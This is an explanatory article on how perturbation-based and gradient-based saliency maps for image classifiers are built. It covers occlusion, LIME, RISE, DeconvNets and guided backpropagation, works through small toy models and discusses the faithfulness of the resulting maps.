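# Perturbation-based saliency maps: how LIME, RISE, occlusion and DeconvNets build them and what they measure

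## What is a saliency map, and how can hiding parts of an image produce one?

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a model's output. It gives each pixel or patch of pixels a number, with higher numbers meaning more influence, and displays the numbers as colours. Researchers use these maps because the models, mostly deep neural networks, are too large for anyone to read directly. Occlusion, LIME and RISE get the numbers by hiding parts of the image, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Other methods take derivatives inside the network, and the two kinds of map often disagree.

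### The classifier and its score

Saliency maps usually explain image classifiers. An image classifier takes in a picture, returns one number for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest number. For example, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs. A saliency map explains one of the classifier's numbers, called the score. The score is usually the probability of one class, which need not be the predicted class.

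The map depends a good deal on which score one picks. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a standard classifier, ResNet50, on a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions included "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep; the network recognised only the white ones as sheep. In a second photograph, of two birds, the network gave 100% to "bird" and 39% to "person" (it rates each class separately, so the figures need not add up to 100). The map for "person" put most of the weight on the left-hand bird. A map is therefore hard to interpret without its score.

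A smaller choice is whether to measure a class's raw number or its probability. Many classifiers first compute a raw number for each class, then turn these into probabilities with a step called softmax, which takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a class therefore also depends on the raw numbers of the other classes. If two classes have raw numbers 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Raising the second number to 1 lowers that probability to 0.73, although the first number hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw number for this reason when they synthesised images typical of a class, and their saliency maps use it as well. RISE uses the probability. This difference alone may explain some of the disagreement between maps.

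### Hiding a region and filling the hole

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) connect the reasoning behind hiding parts of an image to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. The method compares two cases that are the same except that one lacks some factor, and attributes any difference in outcome to that factor. They count 26 explanation methods based on removing features, including occlusion, LIME and RISE.

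The procedure starts by dividing the image into regions, groups of pixels that are hidden or shown together. A region can be a square, a grid cell or an irregular patch of similar colour. A mask specifies which regions stay visible, usually with z = 1 for a visible region and z = 0 for a hidden one.

A classifier takes an input of fixed size, so nobody can literally cut a region out. Something has to fill the hole, and that filler is the replacement value. If x is the original image and x′ is an image made of filler, then the model receives, pixel by pixel,

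z · x + (1 − z) · x′

which is the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In the inventory that Covert and colleagues drew up, occlusion and RISE fill with zeros and LIME fills image regions with a default value. Other methods blur the region, and one has a generative model paint in new content. All of these put something in the picture. A black square is image content like any other, and the model's output can respond to the square as well as to the loss of what was there before.

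Once the filler is fixed, the score depends only on the mask, but there are too many masks to try them all. Four regions give 16 masks, and fifty give more than a thousand trillion. So every method has to choose which masks to try and how to reduce the resulting scores to one number per region. Covert and colleagues describe each method by how it removes features, which model output it tracks, and how it summarises the effects. These choices can be combined in any way. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, RISE averages scores over random masks, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of many masked copies.

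### Black-box and white-box access

Making a saliency map by hiding parts of an image requires only black-box access, which means feeding images to the model and reading its scores. White-box access also includes the network's weights, its activations (the numbers each layer computes on the way to the output) and the derivatives of the score. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a method that ignores the internals works on any model, while one built for a particular kind of model can use its details to give a better-fitted explanation.

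*UNBOX* (2026) considers vision models that outsiders can use only through a programming interface, without access to weights, gradients or training data. Outsiders can still mask an image and query the model, as long as the interface returns a score and not just a label. Because masking methods don't use a model's internals, they can also be applied to different kinds of models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applied RISE-style masks to π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. It used 100 random masks on a 7 × 7 grid, kept each cell with probability 0.3 and filled the rest with a blurred copy of the image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control when comparing explanations across networks of different design, because the procedure is the same for all of them.

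Masking takes more computing time than the simplest white-box method. That last study ran 4,000 masked copies of each image through the network, whereas the white-box method needs a single backward pass.

### Four gradient-based maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. It is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For colour images, they take the absolute value of the derivative in each of the three channels and keep the largest. The idea comes from linear models, where these derivatives are the weights, but a deep network is only roughly linear, and only very close to the image being explained.

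Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. They saw little change beyond about 50 copies.

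A derivative can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative for each pixel along the straight line from a baseline image (often black) to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average derivative is ½, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the results for all the pixels add up to the difference in score between the two images.

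The baseline plays much the same role as the replacement value in masking, and it matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Both results are correct for their baselines, and Sarpong and Commey conclude in their survey that every attribution method depends on such assumptions.

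*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the score's gradient over each feature map to get a weight, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values in the sum to zero. In VGG, a common classifier of the time, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which can show where the cat is but not which whiskers affected the score.

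### Faithful or merely plausible

A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using the network or its training data. For some methods, the two looked much the same. The outline of a bird can therefore seem to explain the prediction "bird" even when, as with the edge detector, it was produced without the model.

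The outline lacks faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of what a person would find important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes a faithful map as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

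A faithful map may look wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier can learn to detect cows from the grass they stand on. The faithful map for "cow" then marks the grass. They also consider a network that relies partly on the road to recognise a car. A test that compares its map with a hand-drawn box around the car will penalise the map for correctly marking the road. *GLIMPSE* (2025) found something similar in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's correct answer about a sports scene drew on the surface and lines of the court, while people had looked at the players.

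So asking people to rate maps does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge by eye whether an explanation matches the model, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the maps does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The alternative is to test the map against the model. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this by deleting pixels in the map's order and measuring how fast the prediction collapsed, even though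 its maps already lined up neatly with the signer's hand.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness more strongly, as accuracy about the model's reasoning process. A masking method cannot observe that process, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways internally will get identical maps from the same masks. Sundararajan and colleagues require this of any attribution method, which seems right if the question is what the output depends on. It is a limitation for someone who wants to know how the network computes that output. In either sense, faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

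### Two toy models

It is hard to see what a method is doing on a real network, because nobody knows the right map in advance. Two small made-up models avoid this problem. Both take an image with four regions, A, B, C and D, and each region has a variable z that is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

AND model: f = 0.1 + 0.2 zA + 0.6 zB zC

OR model: g = 0.1 + 0.8 max(zB, zC)

In the AND model, B and C add 0.6 to the score only when both are visible, as if a classifier needed to see both wheels to recognise a bicycle. Region A adds 0.2 on its own. In the OR model, either B or C is enough and the second adds nothing, like a second sheep in a photograph scored for "sheep". D has no effect in either model, and A has none in the OR model. The formulas compute the score from the mask rather than the pixels, so they already include the effect of the replacement value.

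Since D never matters, eight patterns cover all 16 masks:

| Visible among A, B, C | AND model f | OR model g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B, C | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The table fully describes both models, which score 0.9 on the full image, but the definition of faithfulness does not settle what their maps should be. D should clearly get zero. In the OR model, however, hiding B alone leaves the score at 0.9, while hiding it when C is already hidden lowers the score to 0.1. Whether B "substantially influences" the output therefore depends on what else is visible. Each method handles this dependence differently, and the following sections apply every method to both models.

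## What do DeconvNet maps and occlusion maps each compute?

Occlusion, the simplest masking method, hides one patch of the image at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented it alongside the DeconvNet (short for deconvolutional network). A DeconvNet starts from one number inside the network and works backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels, without hiding any of the image.

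Lists of perturbation methods often include the DeconvNet, mainly because Zeiler and Fergus presented it in the same paper as occlusion. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes occlusion as "input modification", which treats the network as a black box. It classes the DeconvNet as a white-box method because the DeconvNet needs the network's own filters. Zeiler and Fergus used the DeconvNet to find which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit, and occlusion to test whether their classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings.

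### Running the network backwards

They trained their classifier, an eight-layer convolutional network, on 1.3 million photographs. Such a network repeats three operations. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces one feature map. A rectifier, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Max-pooling, which some layers leave out, shrinks the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

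The DeconvNet goes through these operations in reverse. It first needs an ordinary forward pass, during which it records where the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood was. These records are the switches. The user then picks one activation in some layer and sets all the others in that layer to zero. From there the DeconvNet repeats three steps for each layer on the way down:

1. It unpools: each value goes back to the position that the switch recorded, and the rest of the neighbourhood gets zeros.
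2. It rectifies, setting negative values to zero. Feature maps in the forward network never contain negative values after the ReLU, so the reconstructed ones shouldn't either.
3. It applies the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. Every value spreads out over the patch it came from, in the pattern of the filter.

The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph, with some structures stronger than others. Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures for the nine strongest activations of many feature maps. One map in the top convolutional layer responded to nine patches that seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures for debugging. After looking at the first two layers of an earlier network, they reduced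 its 11 × 11 filters to 7 × 7 and halved the step between filter positions, and accuracy improved.

In this form, a DeconvNet starts its backward pass from a unit in a feature map rather than from a class score, so the resulting picture isn't a saliency map for a class. Researchers later started the same backward pass from a class's raw score, and the doubts about DeconvNets mostly concern that version.

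### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared the DeconvNet with the gradient one operation at a time and found that the two procedures differ only at the ReLU. At a convolution, the derivative passes back through the flipped filter, as in step 3. At a max-pooling layer, it passes only to the position that held the largest value, which the switch records.

Here y is the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R is the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the layer above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes the gradient, passes R on if y is positive. The DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive, regardless of y. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. Each method passes on zero when its condition isn't met.

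*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. The paper's network was trained without max-pooling, so it had no switches, and a DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable pictures from its higher layers. Guided backpropagation fixed this by combining ordinary backpropagation's condition for passing a signal back through a ReLU with the DeconvNet's. Its pictures were sharper than a DeconvNet's even in a network with max-pooling. The added condition blocks signals from units that would lower the activation being visualised. The paper describes the result of both methods as an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

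A network with two pixels and three hidden units can show how the two maps differ. Both pixels have the value 1, and the score is f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. Since the score is a weighted sum of the units, each unit's R is its weight.

| Hidden unit | y | R | Gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = max(0, x₁) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₂) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
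| h₃ = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last step multiplies these signals by the weights between pixels and units. The third unit has weight −2 on the first pixel and 1 on the second, so the DeconvNet gives the first pixel 3 − 2 = 1 and the second pixel 0 + 1 = 1. The gradient gives the two pixels 3 and −2, and guided backpropagation gives them 3 and 0.

Only the gradient describes how this network's score responds to small changes in the pixels. Brightening the second pixel lowers the score, yet the DeconvNet gives it the same value as the first, and guided backpropagation gives it zero. The DeconvNet's value for the second pixel comes entirely from a unit that was inactive for this image.

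The two modified rules also depend on how a network computes its function. Suppose the network has two more units, both equal to max(0, x₂), and the score adds 5 times one and subtracts 5 times the other. These two terms cancel for every image, so the function and its gradient are unchanged. But both modified rules block the negative signal and keep the positive one, so the second pixel's number rises from 1 to 6 under the DeconvNet and from 0 to 5 under guided backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as failing the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same map.

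### Why the pictures resemble the photograph

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps look much cleaner than gradient maps, and people tend to find them more convincing. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that these maps look good because they partly reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's output.

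The proof concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer that outputs raw class scores. The network has many filters, and each weight is drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian. The proof also assumes that all image patches have the same magnitude, and it ignores the image's borders.

Consider a single patch y of the image. Under guided backpropagation, the signal that arrives there is a sum of filters, and it includes only those filters w that responded positively to the patch. A random filter can be split into a part that points along the patch and a part that points sideways. Among filters with a positive response, the sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the other, so they cancel on average, while the parts along the patch add up. If the weights have standard deviation c, and filters without a positive response count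 as zero, the average is

(c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

which is a scaled copy of the patch. Overlapping copies of all the patches then rebuild the image. The class enters only through the positive number that multiplies each filter. With random weights these numbers have the same average for every class, so the picture is the same for every class too.

The gradient instead gives noise in this network because its multipliers are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel. A DeconvNet without pooling also gives noise. Its multipliers are all positive, but it includes the filters that responded negatively to the patch, and those cancel the others.

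Max-pooling makes the DeconvNet act like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling neighbourhood is usually a positive response, so the switches send the signal back mostly to units that were active. This restores the condition on y that the DeconvNet's own rule had dropped. The match is imperfect because a neighbourhood may contain no positive response, or several, of which only one survives. Nie and colleagues suspect that this mismatch causes the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures.

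In theory, a fairly accurate copy of a colour image needs at most about a thousand 3 × 3 filters. In an experiment with 256 random 7 × 7 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from an untrained network, and the DeconvNet did the same once the network had a max-pooling layer. The filters must be small because a few pixels are much easier to reconstruct from random directions than a whole image. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes in the entire image, did worse with 70,000 hidden units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

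The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are not random, so Nie and colleagues extend it with a rougher argument. Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so the map recovers only the patches containing those patterns. To explain why the choice of class still doesn't affect the map, they point to VGG-16, where the weights leading into two randomly chosen units of the first fully connected layer have almost the same histogram. This is weak evidence, since weights with identical histograms can be arranged quite differently across the image, and the case for trained networks therefore rests on experiments.

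The experiments give fairly strong evidence that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps depend little on the class being explained. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the trained VGG-16's gradient map changed greatly when the top class was replaced with a randomly chosen one, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two randomly drawn classes was much larger for gradient maps than for the other two methods. When a photograph of a panda was altered very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed and the other two barely did.

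They also combined trained convolutional layers with random fully connected ones. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture as with the fully trained network, even though the fully connected layers turn features into classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran similar tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 photographs and found that neither method's maps depended on the parameters of the later layers. They add that occlusion and other black-box methods can't fail in this way, because they use the network's actual output.

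A DeconvNet map for "tabby" mostly shows which edges and textures get through the convolutional layers, and the map for "dog" would show nearly the same ones. The original use, which starts from a single unit in a feature map, is probably safer because the map can cover only the part of the image that the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus also checked the location independently by covering that part of the image.

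### Sliding a grey square

For occlusion, they moved a grey square across the photograph and ran the classifier at each position. Sarpong and Commey write the result for a patch as

f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

so a large positive number means that hiding the patch lowered the score a lot. The original figures plot the probability of the correct class instead, and there the important places are the ones with low values.

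The first of their three examples is a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the classifier's top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The classifier was evidently using the dog and not just its surroundings. The example also suggests how a drop can be negative. Other classes gain whatever probability "pomeranian" loses, so the dog's face would probably have a negative value in an occlusion map for "tennis ball".

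As the square moved, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the DeconvNet picture, and they took this to validate the DeconvNet. The result supports the region's location, at least in three photographs, but it can't confirm the fine detail inside the region.

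In the other two examples, the two methods highlight different parts of the image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on a wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the classifier was most sensitive to a dog. These results are compatible because the classifier combines many feature maps, and the most active one need not matter most to the class.

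In the two-pixel network, setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score from 1 to −1, and setting the second to zero raises it from 1 to 3, so occlusion assigns them 2 and −2. Like the gradient, occlusion gets the sign of the second pixel right. The gradient gave the first pixel 3, the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in that pixel. Occlusion gives it 2 because it measures the effect of a large change, during which the third unit switches on and offsets part of the drop.

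### From squares to pixels

When the squares overlap, each pixel belongs to several of them, so their drops have to be combined. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a 5 × 5 window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows containing it. This blurs the map. If a single pixel carried all the evidence, every window covering it would produce the full drop, and the map would show a blob nine pixels wide. The pixel directly to its side would get 80% of its value without affecting the score, because 20 of the 25 windows containing that neighbour also contain the decisive pixel.

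The size of the square is a compromise. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), large squares can remove several features at once, while small ones amplify noise and give unstable estimates. Small squares also require more runs of the model. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) gives the number of runs for occlusion without overlap as 1 + (L/w)², for an image L pixels wide and squares w pixels wide. With 16-pixel squares, an ordinary 224-pixel input takes 197 runs. An image 8,192 pixels wide, which is well within the range of medical scans, takes 262,145.

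### One region at a time on the toy models

Occlusion requires five runs of each of the two toy models, one with the full image and four with a single region hidden. The full image scores 0.9 in both. The last row shows the score with everything hidden, which is not one of the occlusion runs.

| Hidden | AND model: score | AND model: drop | OR model: score | OR model: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
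| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| all four | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the AND model the four drops add up to 1.4, although the score can only fall by 0.8. The extra 0.6 appears because B and C add 0.6 to the score only when both are visible. Hiding either one removes all of it, so occlusion counts it twice. If three regions had to be visible together, occlusion would count their joint contribution three times. Each drop correctly measures what happens when that region alone is hidden, but the drops are not shares of the score's total possible fall, because B and C would each account for three quarters of it.

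Occlusion works worse on the OR model. The map is zero everywhere because when either B or C is hidden, the other keeps the score at 0.9. A model that returned 0.9 for every image without using any pixels would get the same map.

According to Sarpong and Commey, occlusion measures a patch's marginal contribution to the full image and ignores every other combination of visible patches. In the OR model, occlusion therefore never tests B with C hidden, the only case where B matters. Starting from a fully hidden image and revealing one region at a time just swaps the errors. B and C then each get 0.8 in the OR model, for a total of 1.6, and zero in the AND model.

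A larger square can help if B and C are next to each other, because hiding both lowers the OR model's score by 0.8, but the map then can't distinguish B from C. If two sheep are at opposite ends of a field, a square must cover nearly the whole photograph to hide both.

### Redundant evidence in real photographs

Real classifiers sometimes behave like the OR model. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough for a confident classification, but removing that patch did not reduce the network's confidence.

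Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such cases systematically, using a VGG network and the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of cells that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when they blurred or blacked out the rest. For 80% of the photographs, ten cells or fewer, at most about a fifth of the area, were enough. Many photographs had more than one such set.

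It is less clear how many photographs have more than one sufficient region, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. With the widest search, it reports an average of 1.87 sufficient sets with no cell in common, but it also reports that 79% of photographs had only one, which would put the average nearer 1.2. On the lower figures, 18% of photographs had two or more separate regions that were each sufficient. Even that is common enough to matter when reading an occlusion map. Occlusion wouldn't necessarily give zero for all of these photographs, though, because a network's score can fall when one region is hidden even if another would have been enough by itself.

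*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) calls the same phenomenon saturation and reports that it is widespread in image classifiers. The softmax step is a likely cause. If two classes have raw numbers of 8 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.9997, and hiding a patch that lowers its raw number by more than a third, to 5, still leaves a probability of 0.993. Measuring the raw number instead avoids this problem, but some saturation can remain, as it did in networks such as Inception V3 and ResNet. This would be expected if the image contains two separate pieces of evidence, each enough to produce the network's answer.

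Faster versions of one-at-a-time removal have the same weakness. Danese and colleagues start with 16 large squares and subdivide only those whose removal changes the score noticeably, which reduced the number of runs to a median of 176 on microscope slides of a billion pixels or more. They warn that redundant evidence can make a relevant square look unimportant, so the search may never subdivide it. A method can discover that B matters in the OR model only if it hides B in at least one image where C is also hidden. Random masks that hide several regions at once will eventually do this.

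## How does LIME turn perturbed images into a map?

LIME hides random combinations of image regions, then fits a linear model to the resulting scores to estimate how much each region contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, whose name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations.

The fitted linear model is a surrogate that approximates the classifier's scores on masked copies of a single image, and its coefficients make up the saliency map. The explanation is local, meaning that it applies only to variations of that image. The network may behave almost linearly across these variations, even though no linear model could approximate a deep network on all photographs.

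### The objective

From a family of simple models G, LIME picks the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

f is the score, and π weights each masked image by its closeness to the original. L measures how poorly g approximates f on the weighted samples, so a low L means high local fidelity. Ω measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. The sum balances accuracy against simplicity, because a surrogate with thousands of coefficients would be as hard to read as the network.

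This formula leaves nearly everything open. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues actually use, g is linear:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

As before, z is 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. Each region has a coefficient w, and the intercept w₀ is the surrogate's prediction for an image with everything hidden. L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

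D is the distance between the masked image and the original, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω is zero if at most K coefficients are non-zero and infinite otherwise, which sets a hard limit on how many the explanation can use.

Finding the best K regions exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates them with a method called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which drives many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso uses Lasso only to select K regions, then re-estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares, because the penalty makes Lasso's own estimates too small.

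### The paper's version and the default code

Most people who use LIME on images run the public code, which differs from the original LIME paper at almost every step. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the code's default procedure, and the source code matches this description.

| Step | 2016 paper | Default code |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | any standard superpixel algorithm | quickshift |
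| Draw masks | pick the number of visible regions uniformly, then the regions at random | keep each region with probability 1/2 |
| Fill hidden regions | grey | the region's mean colour |
| Weight samples | L2 distance | cosine distance, width 0.25 |
| Fit | K-Lasso, K = 10 in the image example | ridge regression on all regions |
| Display | regions with positive coefficients | the five largest positive coefficients |

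LIME's regions are superpixels, connected patches of similar colour and brightness. Quickshift finds them by treating each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and grouping the points around the densest spots. An ordinary photograph has roughly 100 superpixels. The map can only show how important these regions are. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of superpixels could explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

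The next step is to draw the masks, where the default code differs from the paper more than it first appears. If a photograph has 100 superpixels and the code keeps each one visible with probability 1/2, more than 95% of the masks hide between 40 and 60 of them. The first sample is the complete image, but practically every other sample has about half the picture missing. The paper's procedure hides 5 regions as often as 50, so it includes many images that closely resemble the original, and its sampling is more local than the default code's.

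The code fills each hidden region with that region's mean colour, although a comment in the code describes this as the mean colour of the image. It then runs the classifier on 1,000 masked copies. Each run returns a probability for every class, so the same runs can be used to make several maps. By default, the code fits a separate surrogate for each of the five most probable classes. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes.

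The code computes each perturbed image's weight from the cosine distance D between its mask and the mask that shows everything. If a fraction t of the regions is hidden, D = 1 − √(1 − t), so the weight depends only on how many regions are hidden, as Garreau and Mardaoui note. An image with half its regions hidden gets a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden gets 0.14. An L2 distance between the images themselves would also depend on how large the hidden regions are and how much they contrast with the filler. Unlike the paper's formula, the code's kernel divides D² by twice the squared width, so its width of 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 in the paper's formula.

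LIME fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares, with λ = 1. With 1,000 samples, the penalty shrinks each coefficient by only about 1%, so Garreau and Mardaoui set λ to zero in their analysis. The code sets K, the limit on the number of regions, to 100,000 by default, so in practice every superpixel gets a coefficient.

LIME's default display shows only the five highest positive coefficients. It can also show negative regions, colouring them red and positive regions green. The documentation of VisuaLIME, a separate package, calls this colouring somewhat misleading because the strength of the colour does not depend on the size of the coefficient.

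Other packages offer LIME with different settings. Xplique's *Lime* draws 150 samples and uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45. DIANNA's *lime_image* runs the original code with 5,000 samples and a width of 25. The cosine distance between two masks can't exceed 1, so at that width every sample has a weight above 0.999 and the weighting has almost no effect. "LIME with default settings" is therefore ambiguous without the package name.

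### LIME on the toy models

The toy models have only 16 masks, so one can fit the surrogate to all of them, with equal weights and no penalty. A region's coefficient is then the average score over the eight masks that show it minus the average over the eight that hide it. For B in the AND model, these averages are 0.5 and 0.2, which gives a coefficient of 0.3.

| | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
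| A | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Surrogate's prediction for the full image | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Model's score for the full image | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R squared | 0.71 | 0.67 |

LIME clearly improves on occlusion here. In the OR model, it gives B and C 0.4 each instead of zero, because a quarter of the masks hide both. In the AND model, it divides their joint contribution of 0.6 between them, whereas occlusion counts it twice.

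The coefficients add up to 0.8 in both models, which is how far the score can fall, but the two match only because no more than two regions interact. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 if all the pixels of some shape are lit and 0 otherwise. When the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), because a region makes a difference only if the other p − 1 are visible too. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit with five runs of LIME, using 1,000 samples per run. Two regions get 1/2 each, which agrees with the AND model, where the coefficient is 0.3, half of 0.6. Three regions get 1/4 each, which adds up to only 0.75. With ten regions, the detector would return 1 for about one masked copy in a thousand, so LIME would have almost no variation in the score to fit.

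The surrogate's predictions are less accurate than its coefficients suggest. For the AND model, it is off by 0.15 on every mask and predicts a negative probability for the fully hidden image. For the OR model, it predicts a probability of 1.1 for the full image. A linear formula can't represent that B matters only when C is visible, or only when C is hidden.

R squared measures how large these errors are. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the scores. For the AND model, it is 1 − 0.0225/0.0775, or 0.71. R squared deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the coefficients alone don't reveal the interaction. A model that added 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C would have the same map as the OR model, but an R squared of 1.

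The public code returns an R squared with every explanation and the surrogate's prediction for the original image, which the user can compare with the model's score. However, it computes R squared on the samples it used for the fit, which makes the value too high. With 100 regions and 1,000 samples, a fit to random numbers would have an R squared of about 0.1.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME identifies the right features by applying it to classifiers whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label book reviews and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each classifier to at most ten words per prediction. LIME selected ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each set, using 15,000 samples per review. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both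 kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

One rival method repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the predicted class. It did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often didn't change the prediction. Occlusion has the same weakness on the OR model, and LIME's success here is good evidence that hiding many features at once helps. However, the test checks only whether the right words are in the list, not whether their coefficients are right. It also provides little evidence about deep networks and photographs, where nobody has a list of the features the model uses.

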